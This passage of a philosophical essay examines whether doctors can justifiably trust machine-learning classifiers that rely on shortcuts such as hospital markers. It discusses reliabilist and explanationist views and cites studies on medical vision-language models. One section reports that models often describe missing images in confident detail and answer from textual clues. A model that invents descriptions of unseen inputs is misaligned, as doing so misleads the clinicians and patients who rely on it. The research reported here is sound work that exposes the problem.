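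The medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. The researchers deliberately recreated the flawed early Covid-19 datasets by combining X-rays from GitHub and the NIH, then built a classifier on PubMedCLIP's numerical representations of the images. The classifier scored 88.6% overall. It identified all 45 NIH test images as Covid-negative, but wrongly labeled 40% of the 25 Covid-negative images from GitHub as positive. An analysis showed that PubMedCLIP rated Covid-positive X-rays as similar because of writing on them.

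BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' Berlin institute, traces this to CLIP and warns that such base models become "a single point of failure". The truck experiment is better evidence for this than the X-rays, because twenty-five images are very few and a classifier trained on that mixture of sources could easily have learned a shortcut without CLIP.

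A flaw inherited from a general-purpose model can at least be repaired in that model. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the truck classifier scored 85.0% even with the logos. Removing those parts would presumably be a bad idea for a task that involves reading.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied programs that inspect factory products by flagging photographs that differ from photographs of normal products. One such program missed 4% of defects, but it missed 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The program had been relying on fine visual noise to tell defective products from normal ones, and the new method smoothed that noise away. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between two pictures in base models also depends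 partly on file compression and the model of camera.

### Medical questions without the image

Many current systems take an image and a question, and reply in words. One way to check whether they use the image is to leave it out, much as Gururangan and colleagues left out the premise.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, with and without the pictures, on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. With the picture, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4%. Without it, they scored 37.7% and 37.1%, while guessing would have scored 20%. The older GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the picture, as a doctor would want, so it scored only 3.4%.

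Some of the clues were in the wrong answer options. When the researchers replaced these with irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the picture fell to 20%. Its score with the picture rose to 90.9%, since the wrong options were now easy to rule out. Reordering the options lowered the score without the picture to 32.0% but didn't lower the score with the picture.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They rightly call this brittle, but GPT-5 was evidently using the pictures some of the time, because a model that ignored them and kept its old answers could have scored at most about 17%.

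*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions about images and videos, three of them medical or biological. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing images in confident detail. GPT-5.1 mostly did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention this, so a developer who uses that method to find questions whose wording gives away the answer will miss some of them.

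The researchers also trained a small language model, which could not process images, on a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the text of the questions contains many clues to the answers, though the leading models may not use them to the same extent.

For three of the question sets, the published counts make it possible to compare models with and without images:

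| Questions | GPT-5.1, with and without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without | Gemini 3 Pro, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 62%, 44% | 64%, 45% | 69%, 32% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 66%, 44% | 66%, 49% | 78%, 38% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76%, 48% | 68%, 50% | 81%, 45% |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor with the images and worse without them. Either it got more from the images or it was more likely to report that they were missing, and either would be an improvement. However, Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions of models describe missing images more often than older versions do. All these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

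Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. This is below the 20% expected from random guessing on questions with five options. The score makes the model look worse than it is, because the filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had failed to answer correctly without the image.

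Removing the image also does not show whether a model was using it when it was there. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. They tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A model that reads X-rays properly should change its answer when the correct answer for the new X-ray is different, and keep it otherwise.

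LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14% of its correct answers both for X-rays that changed the right answer and for those that didn't. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B did better, changing about half of their correct answers when the right answer changed and about a quarter when it hadn't. Size did not predict performance here, since the Mistral model is by far the largest of the five and MedGemma the smallest.

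Gemma also declined to answer any question about a finding when there was no X-ray. Given a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest". Without an image, Qwen3-VL still gave the same answer to 64% of the questions it had originally got right.

Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor way to discover these failures. On the questions where the finding was always present, a language model that received no images outscored Gemma, with 91.8%, because it nearly always answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

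Some medical models receive the radiologist's written report as well as the X-ray. In *ModaLens* (2026), one such model scored 93.1% with both, 91.3% without the X-ray and 77.3% without the report, which is less than the 84.6% it would have scored by answering yes every time. The model's answers were mostly right, and a radiologist's report is a sensible thing to rely on. But a doctor who took those answers as a second opinion on the X-ray would mostly be getting the radiologist's opinion again.

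## The reliabilist view: the models were never reliable

Reliabilists can answer these cases without changing their theory. If a classifier that relies on hospital markers fails at another hospital, it was never a reliable way to diagnose pneumonia there. Reliabilism therefore never implied that a doctor at that hospital was justified in believing its diagnoses.

Reliabilists define reliability as how often a process produces true beliefs in the conditions where people use it. A model's score on held-out data is only evidence of its reliability. With shortcut classifiers, that evidence was misleading because the test images contained the same shortcut as the training images. Reliabilists conclude that people measured reliability badly in these cases, and that this is no reason to think justification depends on anything besides reliability.

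Critics who call the doctor's belief unjustified agree with reliabilism on this point. To refute reliabilism, they would need an example of a model that really is reliable where people use it but still does not justify belief in its outputs.

### The right score for the wrong patients

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has written the fullest defence of reliabilism about algorithms. One of his examples, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), is the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and the value for its horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store. The earlier flights were good evidence that the modules were reliable on Ariane 4, but not that they would be reliable on Ariane 5.

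In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán treats reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm is one that would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet. His earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, called the view frequentist, which suggests judging reliability by the outputs so far. Durán thinks the difference matters little, but it matters a good deal for models that use shortcuts. A classifier that has only been given X-rays on which marker and disease occur together can have an excellent record even if it would often be wrong when they occur separately.

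The mathematics of testing fits this view. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a held-out score comes with a guarantee. Suppose developers draw *n* test examples at random from a population and never train the model on them. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the score differing from the model's true accuracy in that population by *t* or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With 1,000 test X-rays, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is under 1.4%. But the guarantee covers only the population that supplied the test examples.

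In the invented example of hospitals A and B, then, the laboratory correctly measured the marker rule's accuracy as 90% on an equal mixture of patients from the two hospitals. Now suppose that hospital C puts the marker on every X-ray and 100 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The rule outputs "pneumonia" for all 1,000 and is right about 100 of them, so a doctor at C who relies on it will be wrong about nine patients in ten.

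A population can be the wrong one for measuring reliability even if it includes the patients a doctor is comparing. Zech and colleagues' score for two hospitals pooled together fairly measured the model's performance on the pool, but it would have misled a doctor comparing patients within either hospital.

Smart and colleagues conclude that people must restrict the domains in which they count a model as reliable. Their example from nature of what happens otherwise is the dragonfly, which finds water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light much more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues present this as a reliable process making an error. Where there is a lot of oil, it would be better to say the process is no longer reliable.

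A domain can also change while the model stays the same. Grote and colleagues mention that as Covid-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Smart and colleagues add that accuracy can fall even if only the frequency of each label changes. A hospital that tested a model properly last year may therefore need to test it again.

The bad-measurement argument is weaker for a doctor who keeps reading X-rays from both A and B. The marker rule is still right 90% of the time on that mixture. A pure reliabilist must either accept that this doctor is justified or explain why patients at other hospitals should count.

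### Trusting a model without looking inside it

If held-out scores can mislead, reliabilists need another way to tell whether a model is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) took up this problem for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. Nobody can check every step of a long simulation the way a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

They concluded that the evidence has to come from outside the program, and they listed four sources. Researchers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result is just a product of the model's simplifications, look at how well similar methods have worked, and ask experts. Durán calls this approach computational reliabilism.

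Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied reliabilism to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it gives is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Under their formal definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has produced a good set of results by luck. The trouble with a held-out score is that it can look the same for both systems.

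Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools would help. If a tool lists the size, shape and colour of a mole as the features a skin cancer classifier relied on, the doctor has to trust the tool, which is usually opaque as well. This is a good argument against accepting an explanation without checking it, but it does not rule out using explanations as evidence. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, if a tool reliably identified the features a model used, people would be justified in believing its output without knowing how it worked.

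In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan also argued that people can justify using a model without knowing its inner workings. According to Grote and colleagues, she made exceptions for scientific discovery, where understanding a model may suggest hypotheses, and for public trust. They are not convinced by the exception for discovery, since scientists have to test a hypothesis wherever it came from. Neither exception has much to do with whether a doctor should believe a particular diagnosis.

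Babic, Cohen and Savulescu reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They think an effective explanation has to give the reason that actually moved an agent to act, and that the available explanation methods cannot do this for a model. A justification only has to give a good reason for accepting the output, so they argue that a justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

Medicine offers some support for this position, because doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

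But these examples support careful testing on patients, which the shortcut classifiers had not been through. They don't justify trusting a model because of its held-out score.

### What counts as a sign of reliability

In his later work, Durán groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and how well a model performs in a new domain. The second is how far the system incorporates established scientific knowledge, and the third is scrutiny by other scientists and the public. Any of these could expose a shortcut. External tests measure performance in a new domain, and DeGrave and colleagues' work on the Covid-19 classifiers is an example of scrutiny by other scientists.

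The demand for scientific knowledge is the hardest to reconcile with pure reliabilism. Durán's main example in *Beyond Transparency* is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, which is not quite what an AUC measures. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

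Durán holds that Wu and Zhang were not justified in believing, from facial traits alone, that anyone was a criminal, however accurately the network sorted photographs. He points out that the network had no connection with psychological or social research on crime.

A pure reliabilist cannot quite say this, because if the network really were right about 95% of the people on whom the police would use it, pure reliabilism would imply that the police were justified in believing its outputs. But a pure reliabilist can argue that the network would probably be less accurate on those people than its score suggests. Nothing in the research on crime suggests that faces are that informative, so the network may well have been using some peculiarity of the photographs. Durán has a similar suspicion, and wonders in a footnote whether the network would be as accurate on a larger and more diverse collection.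 On this view, background knowledge matters because it helps to predict errors, and justification still depends only on reliability.

Durán and Jongsma face a similar difficulty. They argue that trust does not require transparency, but then call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. They admit they have not worked out how the two ideas combine. If they mean that looking inside a model can provide useful evidence of its reliability, a pure reliabilist can agree. But if transparency is strictly necessary, justified trust does require some knowledge of how the model works.

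Grote and colleagues object instead that these indicators are a collection of good practices with no overarching theory, and that some depend on the field having settled standards for using models. This can make the indicators misleading. Several of the early Covid-19 papers shared the same flawed data, so anyone who looked for a history of similar successes would have found one.

### Rare but serious errors

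Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect, and then picks out an innocent person. One more error hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys argued that a sufficiently serious error can still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

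Shortcuts can cause errors of this kind, as when a classifier that relies on chest drains misses an untreated pneumothorax.

Durán accepts that this is a real problem for reliabilism, though he worries that giving up on a program after a single error amounts to demanding certainty. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions, since an error that does not recur may have been bad luck. Rerunning it will not do much to identify shortcuts, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same X-ray. A repeated error would be systematic, but it could have many causes.

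When a model makes systematic errors, Durán asks what was wrong with the evidence that it was reliable. Sometimes the conditions have changed. For example, a face-recognition program tested on bare faces may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in it until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program, much as a person might stop trusting their eyesight in fog. In other cases, the evidence was the wrong kind from the start, and Durán judges the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's network to be evidence of this kind.

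Sometimes nobody had thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán concedes that technical measures do little about problems nobody knows of, and relies here on scientific debate and on doctors checking a patient's history. This is sensible, but it means a reliabilist may not find a shortcut until after it has caused a serious error.

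A stricter reliabilist could give Humphreys a simpler answer. The seriousness of an error affects what people should do with a belief, but not how many of their beliefs are true. The chest-drain classifier is unreliable for untreated patients, however well it does overall, and a doctor with an untreated patient should care about its accuracy for such patients. This answer works only if the reliabilist is entitled to treat untreated patients as the relevant group.

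### Being justified and being able to show it

Suppose one doctor reads X-rays from A and B, another works at C, and both have seen the classifier's score of 90%. According to pure reliabilism, only the first doctor is justified in believing the classifier, but neither can tell this from the score. Critics object that this standard is of little use to a doctor who has a patient to treat.

Reliabilists reply that being justified is different from being able to show it. Smart and colleagues compare a model to human vision. People can know that a door is closed by looking at it, without first having to prove that their eyes are reliable. The doctor at C may be blameless, since it was reasonable to trust a good score. Reliabilists can admit this and still deny that the doctor's belief was justified.

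This reply works better for eyesight than for classifiers. A doctor who has read a test report probably reasons that the program is right 90% of the time, so a patient it labels "pneumonia" probably has pneumonia. For Goldman, that conclusion is justified only if the doctor's belief about the program's accuracy is also justified. But the doctor formed that belief by assuming that a held-out score would carry over to a new hospital, and the X-ray studies suggest that this assumption is not very reliable.

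Reliabilists can therefore criticise the doctor at C for more than bad luck. They can also criticise a doctor who reasons the same way but happens to have a good model. On this reading, it matters what the user knows about how the model was tested, but it still doesn't matter whether they know what the model responds to.

People also sometimes do have to show their justification to others. Smart and colleagues argue that a prisoner with a high risk score should be able to challenge it, and that a person should have to answer for it. A model can be accurate without meeting either requirement.

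Durán and Jongsma likewise separate being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. Two doctors may believe a program's warning that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One gives antibiotics at once, and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Knowing that the program is reliable does not settle which doctor is right.

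### Learning about the marker

A defeater is information that removes a belief's justification, like the lie that Jones's parents told him in Goldman's example. A doctor who learns that a classifier responds to a marker also has a defeater, because this is a reason to doubt the classifier, even though it isn't evidence about any patient's lungs.

Durán's account includes defeaters. A user may rely on an indicator of reliability, such as a test score, unless a better indicator is available that would lead the user to give up the belief. For the marker classifier, a better indicator might be an external test. Whether a user has a defeater depends on what "available" means. Jones already had the evidence he ignored. If tests that nobody has run yet also count as available, many people who trust a shortcut classifier have a defeater without knowing it.

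A doctor can be justified in trusting a model without knowing what it responds to, but finding out can be a defeater that removes the justification. Of two doctors who read X-rays from A and B, the one who has never heard of the marker may be justified while the better-informed one is not. Ignorance can preserve justification in the same way with eyesight, odd as that seems. A visitor who sees a red wall is justified in believing it is red, but loses that justification when a guide says the room has red lighting, even if the guide is mistaken.

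Strictly speaking, this is no longer pure reliabilism, because a defeater can cancel the justification that reliability provides. But the change is small, Goldman had already made it in 1979, and it does not require anyone to know how a model works. The concession would be much bigger if learning about the marker removed justification for a reason unrelated to reliability.

We can find out by giving the doctor more information. Suppose the doctor who knows about the marker then learns that the classifier was right about 1,800 of the last 2,000 patients from A and B, and that neither hospital will change its markers or its mix of patients. A pure reliabilist should say the doctor is justified again, because the marker was worrying only as a sign of future errors. Someone who says the doctor still shouldn't believe the output, because it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, thinks justification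 requires more than reliability.

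## The explanationist view: trust requires knowing what the model responds to

Explanationists think that justified belief in a classifier's output requires, in addition to a good test record, some knowledge of what the classifier responds to and why that bears on the answer. DeGrave and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their Covid-19 study. They doubted that external tests were enough, because shortcuts such as the patient's position can carry over to a new hospital. They called explainable AI, meaning methods that show what a model's output depends on, a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

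Reliabilists can agree that knowing what a model responds to would be useful evidence, but explanationists must show that it is necessary for trust. Their best argument is about how a doctor uses a model's test record to draw a conclusion about the next patient.

### From past patients to the next one

A record of past test cases supports a prediction about a new case only if there is reason to think that whatever produced the record will persist. In the example of hospitals A and B, the classifier scored 90% because it responded to the marker and most of the patients with pneumonia were at the hospital that used markers. If either changes, the record no longer supports a prediction about the next patient. Any reason to expect the classifier to keep scoring 90% must therefore concern the marker, and a doctor who has no idea what the classifier responds to cannot have such a reason.

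The mathematics of machine learning supports the first half of this argument. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets out the standard guarantee for a training method. The method $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $m$ labelled examples from a population $D$, and picks one rule $h$ from a fixed set of rules $H$. $L_D(h)$ is how often a rule makes errors on cases from $D$. If the method is a good one and the sample is large enough, then

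$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\left[L_D(A(S)) \le \min_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

For any $D$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the chosen rule's error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error rate of any rule in the set. But like the guarantee for a held-out score, this covers only cases from $D$, and the formula gives no reason to think that next year's patients will come from $D$.

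*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) comes closest to making the persistence argument. Duede argues that success on held-back data can't by itself justify believing that a model is reliable. Training often produces many models that score equally well but behave very differently in use. In some fields, unusual cases are also so common and varied that even a large test set will miss many of them. Scientists would have to look inside the models to find out which ones will work well in use, and mostly they can't.

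The second half of the argument, that the reason must concern what the model responds to, is more doubtful. One point in its favour is that hospitals are always hiring people, updating software and buying scanners. A doctor needs to know that nothing relevant has changed, and which changes are relevant depends on what the classifier uses. If a new technician forgets the markers, a classifier that responds to them will fail, but one that responds to the lungs will be unaffected.

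But a doctor could have some reason to expect the classifier to be right about the next patient even if no one has identified the features it uses. The hospital could retest it every month on recent patients, or learn that it has worked at twenty very different hospitals. Monthly testing detects a change only after the classifier has made errors. Still, the persistence argument seems to show only that a record of accuracy is not enough by itself. Knowing what the model responds to is one way to get a further reason to trust it.

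Knowing what a model responds to doesn't provide certainty. A doctor who learns that a classifier responds to cloudy patches in the lungs must still assume that cloudy patches will go on being a sign of pneumonia, but radiologists have tested that assumption for generations, in all sorts of hospitals. A classifier that responds to the markers on one hospital's X-rays depends on pneumonia patients continuing to go to that hospital, and nobody has comparable evidence that they will.

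The argument also gives no reason to criticise the doctor who knows about the marker and knows that neither hospital will change, since that doctor knows exactly what has to stay the same for the model to stay reliable.

### How much would a doctor need to know?

"Knowing what a model responds to" could mean at least three things. The most modest is knowing which features of the input affect the output, such as a marker or a cloudy patch. A doctor might also need to know why those features are connected to the disease, for example because infection fills the air spaces of the lung with fluid. The most demanding is knowing how the model internally computes a diagnosis from the pixels.

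People have often had the first kind of knowledge without the others. Duede points out that alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH, and that scientists used mercury thermometers because mercury's expansion closely tracked the temperature, though they had no theory of why. Duede thinks they were justified in trusting these instruments because they had good reason to believe that a stable physical process connected the instrument to the world. He does not think this defence works for a neural network, whose output depends on a learned mathematical function, not on a law of nature.

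The contrast is less sharp than that, because a physical process does connect an X-ray classifier to the patient's lungs. The lungs affect the image, and the image affects the output. But the marker affects the image too. The alchemists could try litmus on vinegar and then on water, and see that the colour changed with the acidity. A doctor with only a test score has no such evidence. So the litmus example supports asking which features matter, but it counts against asking for more.

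Duede is not quite an explanationist. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but on some ground that philosophers have not yet described. Grote and colleagues object that he doesn't say what this ground might be, apart from better tools for interpreting models. In their own survey, they call inspecting the reasons for a model's predictions a "central, if not necessary" way to assess its reliability, which leaves open whether trust requires it.

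Explanationists have good reason not to require a full understanding of how a neural network was trained, since perhaps nobody could ever be justified in trusting one by that standard. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish between not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network uses and not understanding how training produced the network. Small differences in a network's starting values or training data can greatly change the course of training. Removing this sensitivity would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is permanent.

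### Understanding a disease and believing a diagnosis

Several philosophers who ask for insight into models are writing about scientific understanding. They ask whether a model can help people understand why something happens, which is a different question from whether a doctor should believe a prediction.

The best-known proposal is in Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which introduces the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about. Sullivan's first example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling originally ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Knowing more about the computer code would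 not have shown whether they actually do, because that depends on how people choose their homes, and researchers gathered evidence on that only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One of them, Mount Sinai's Deep Patient, predicted 78 medical problems from patients' records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, though this should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test doesn't distinguish one patient from another. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The network therefore offers only limited insight into why people become ill.

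Another network classified photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Sullivan thinks it can provide more understanding, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.

The third model was trained on photographs from dating sites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But many of the features it used came from grooming or from how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the model provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

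Sullivan argues that opacity isn't the main obstacle to understanding, since the networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand. She asks for evidence of why the features are connected to the thing predicted, and rejects the demand to know the internal computation. In a later paper, she says that what matters is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on.

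The melanoma example shows why the modest demand matters as well. Medical knowledge connects the look of a mole to cancer, but it doesn't show that a particular network is responding to the mole. Winkler and colleagues found that one such network relied partly on surgical ink. Sullivan allows for this, saying that saliency maps can help identify models that use a proxy, such as the snow behind a wolf, and that people should then reject those models as unsuitable.

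None of this shows that doctors should disbelieve Deep Patient. Doctors order tests for good reasons, so a record of which tests a patient has had may predict illness very well, even if it explains nothing about how the illness develops.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified the problem. She says machine-learning models are already grounded in data about the world, but people don't know the causal mechanisms behind the correlations these models find. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She compares the models to what philosophers call phenomenological models, which fit the observations without explaining them. Physicists had such a model for hydrogen, a simple formula for the wavelengths of the light it emits, more than twenty years before Niels Bohr's theory of the atom explained why the formula worked. They were surely justified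 in using it to predict wavelengths. Jensen may well be right about what understanding requires, but justified belief in a prediction seems to require less.

Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, thinks that Sullivan's account does not go far enough. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, he restates his 2022 argument that neural networks are opaque in two ways. People often don't know in detail how a network works, which is also true of complicated computer simulations. They also may not know what the network has learned from its data, and Boge thinks this second kind of opacity is new.

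His example is a 2018 experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, whose network distinguished known particles from new ones in collision data. The network failed when they statistically erased the information about certain quantities, such as the masses of short-lived particles, so it had evidently learned those quantities on its own. The physicists could discover this because they already used the same quantities and knew what to erase. If a network relies on a pattern that nobody has a concept for, even the modest demand to know which features matter may be very hard to meet.

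Boge is also concerned with understanding. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has contributed to more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 300,000 known from experiments. It does not explain why proteins fold as they do, but that is no reason to doubt a particular structure. Scientists can also often check a prediction before relying on it. In a separate paper on scientific discovery, Duede (2022) argues that a model's opacity need not matter when its outputs are part of a wider process that includes such checks. Doctors, by contrast, often have to treat the patient before anyone can check the diagnosis.

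### Knowing when not to use a model

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato argues that a model's predictions, however impressive, never justify trust on their own, because nobody can be sure that future data will resemble past data. Scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before finding conditions in which they fail. Any estimate of how often a model will be wrong therefore depends on assumptions that testing cannot fully establish.

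Scorzato acknowledges that this is just as true of physics as of machine learning, but he thinks scientists can usually deal with it better. They state the conditions under which a theory applies in terms of things they can measure, and they can withhold a prediction when those conditions don't hold. Developers can rarely do this for a neural network, because they don't know which features it has learned to use. A notice that the model was valid only where the sicker patients' X-rays have a marker would have warned the doctor at hospital C.

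Scorzato asks for knowledge of a model's assumptions, meaning everything needed to reproduce its outputs. He doesn't ask anyone to follow the internal computation. Many results in modern science depend on millions of computer operations that no expert could reproduce by hand, and he calls the demand to understand them all "an act of desperation", made when people don't know which details matter. For a theory in physics, the assumptions may be a few equations. Nobody has found a comparably short list for neural networks, so their assumptions have to include either the network's enormous set of internal numbers, or the starting values of those numbers and all the training data. He thinks that the longer the list is, the less plausible any assessment of the model's reliability will be.

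Scorzato's standard is stricter than the persistence argument requires. A network that relies on the marker may have millions of parameters, which would make it hard to interpret by that standard. But a doctor can predict where it will fail by knowing only that it responds to the marker and which hospitals use markers.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The main reply to explanationists is that medicine has never met their standard. If doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin and lithium without knowing how the drugs worked, it is hard to see why they should have to know how a classifier works.

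Explanationists can answer that drugs are tested in randomised trials, whereas the training data were not randomised. Suppose doctors give a new drug mostly to their healthier patients. Those patients will recover more often even if the drug does nothing. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to luck, including differences nobody has thought of. If the treated patients do clearly better, the drug is very probably the reason. Patients were not assigned to hospital A at random, so the marker and pneumonia remained associated in the training data.

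(Aspirin itself is an awkward example for this answer. Doctors had been using it for about half a century before randomised drug trials became established.)

A randomised trial of the classifier wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though the answer is right about training data. In a trial at A and B, chance would decide which patients' doctors see the classifier's output. If the classifier is right more often than the doctors are on their own, the trial could show a real benefit, and that benefit would be due to the classifier and not to any difference between the two groups of patients. But every X-ray from A would still have a marker and no X-ray from B would, so nobody could tell from the trial that the classifier was useless at C.

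Such trials are still worth running because they test whether doctors make better decisions with the model than without it, which is what matters to patients. Grote and colleagues recommend them for this reason, but warn that trials of machine-learning models raise difficulties that drug trials do not, which could make the results less trustworthy.

Researchers would have to randomise the marker itself to expose the shortcut. If they tossed a coin for each X-ray from A and B to decide whether it had a marker, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 90% to about 50%. This is a better test, and it is also an explanation in the modest sense, because it shows which feature the classifier uses, though not how the classifier computes its answer. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping markers between X-rays, so their demand for explanation and the reliabilists' demand for better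 tests can lead to the same experiment.

Drug trials depend on more than randomisation. A trial in one city is useful in another because doctors have reason to think that the drug acts on the body and that bodies in the two cities are much alike. When they doubt this, as with young children or people with failing kidneys, they want separate evidence. So even when doctors don't know how a drug works, they know something about what its effects are likely to depend on.

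An explanationist could say that doctors lack this sort of knowledge about classifiers. But a reliabilist can reply that the knowledge comes from experience. Drugs that worked in one city have usually worked in the next, while X-ray classifiers have often done worse at a new hospital. If classifiers that passed tests at twenty varied hospitals almost always worked at the twenty-first, a doctor there would have good reason to trust one without knowing which features it used. The comparison with drugs therefore supports better and broader trials more than a general requirement to explain. The case for explanation is strongest where nobody has run those trials, as with the early Covid-19 classifiers, because a doctor then has little else to help judge whether a good score will last.

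## The view that such models can justify belief without giving knowledge

Suppose hospitals A and B never change, so a shortcut classifier keeps its good score. Some philosophers would agree with pure reliabilists that a doctor there is justified in believing its outputs, but say the doctor still doesn't know what is wrong with any of the patients, because even a correct output is partly luck.

Vandenburgh argues that a reliable model that is right for the wrong reasons can justify belief without giving knowledge. He thinks this is not enough for trust, because people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

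### A clock, some barns and a bus

Epistemic luck is luck that keeps a true belief from being knowledge, as in Gettier's cases. Bertrand Russell had already described such a case in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Checking a clock is a reliable way to tell the time, so the belief is justified as well as true, but the person doesn't know that it is noon.

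A classifier that relies on a hospital's marker resembles the stopped clock, since the marker is as unrelated to the patient's lungs as the clock's hands are to the time. But Vandenburgh points out that the person with the clock used a good method and happened to look at a broken clock, whereas a shortcut classifier depends on luck every time anyone uses it.

In an example that Goldman published in 1976, the method is fine and the surroundings are the problem. Henry is driving through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like real barns. He happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that it is one. His eyesight is good and he is looking at a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same thing about any of the fakes. (Other versions change how far the fakes extend, which raises the question of where a method has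 to be reliable.)

Vandenburgh compares this to a classifier that can tell Covid-19 from healthy lungs but labels SARS as Covid-19. Where SARS is very rare, the classifier's diagnoses can be knowledge. He argues that at a hospital with many SARS patients, none of its Covid-19 diagnoses are knowledge, even the correct ones, because each correctly diagnosed patient could easily have been someone with SARS. The classifier is the same in both places, and it may be using the right part of the X-ray.

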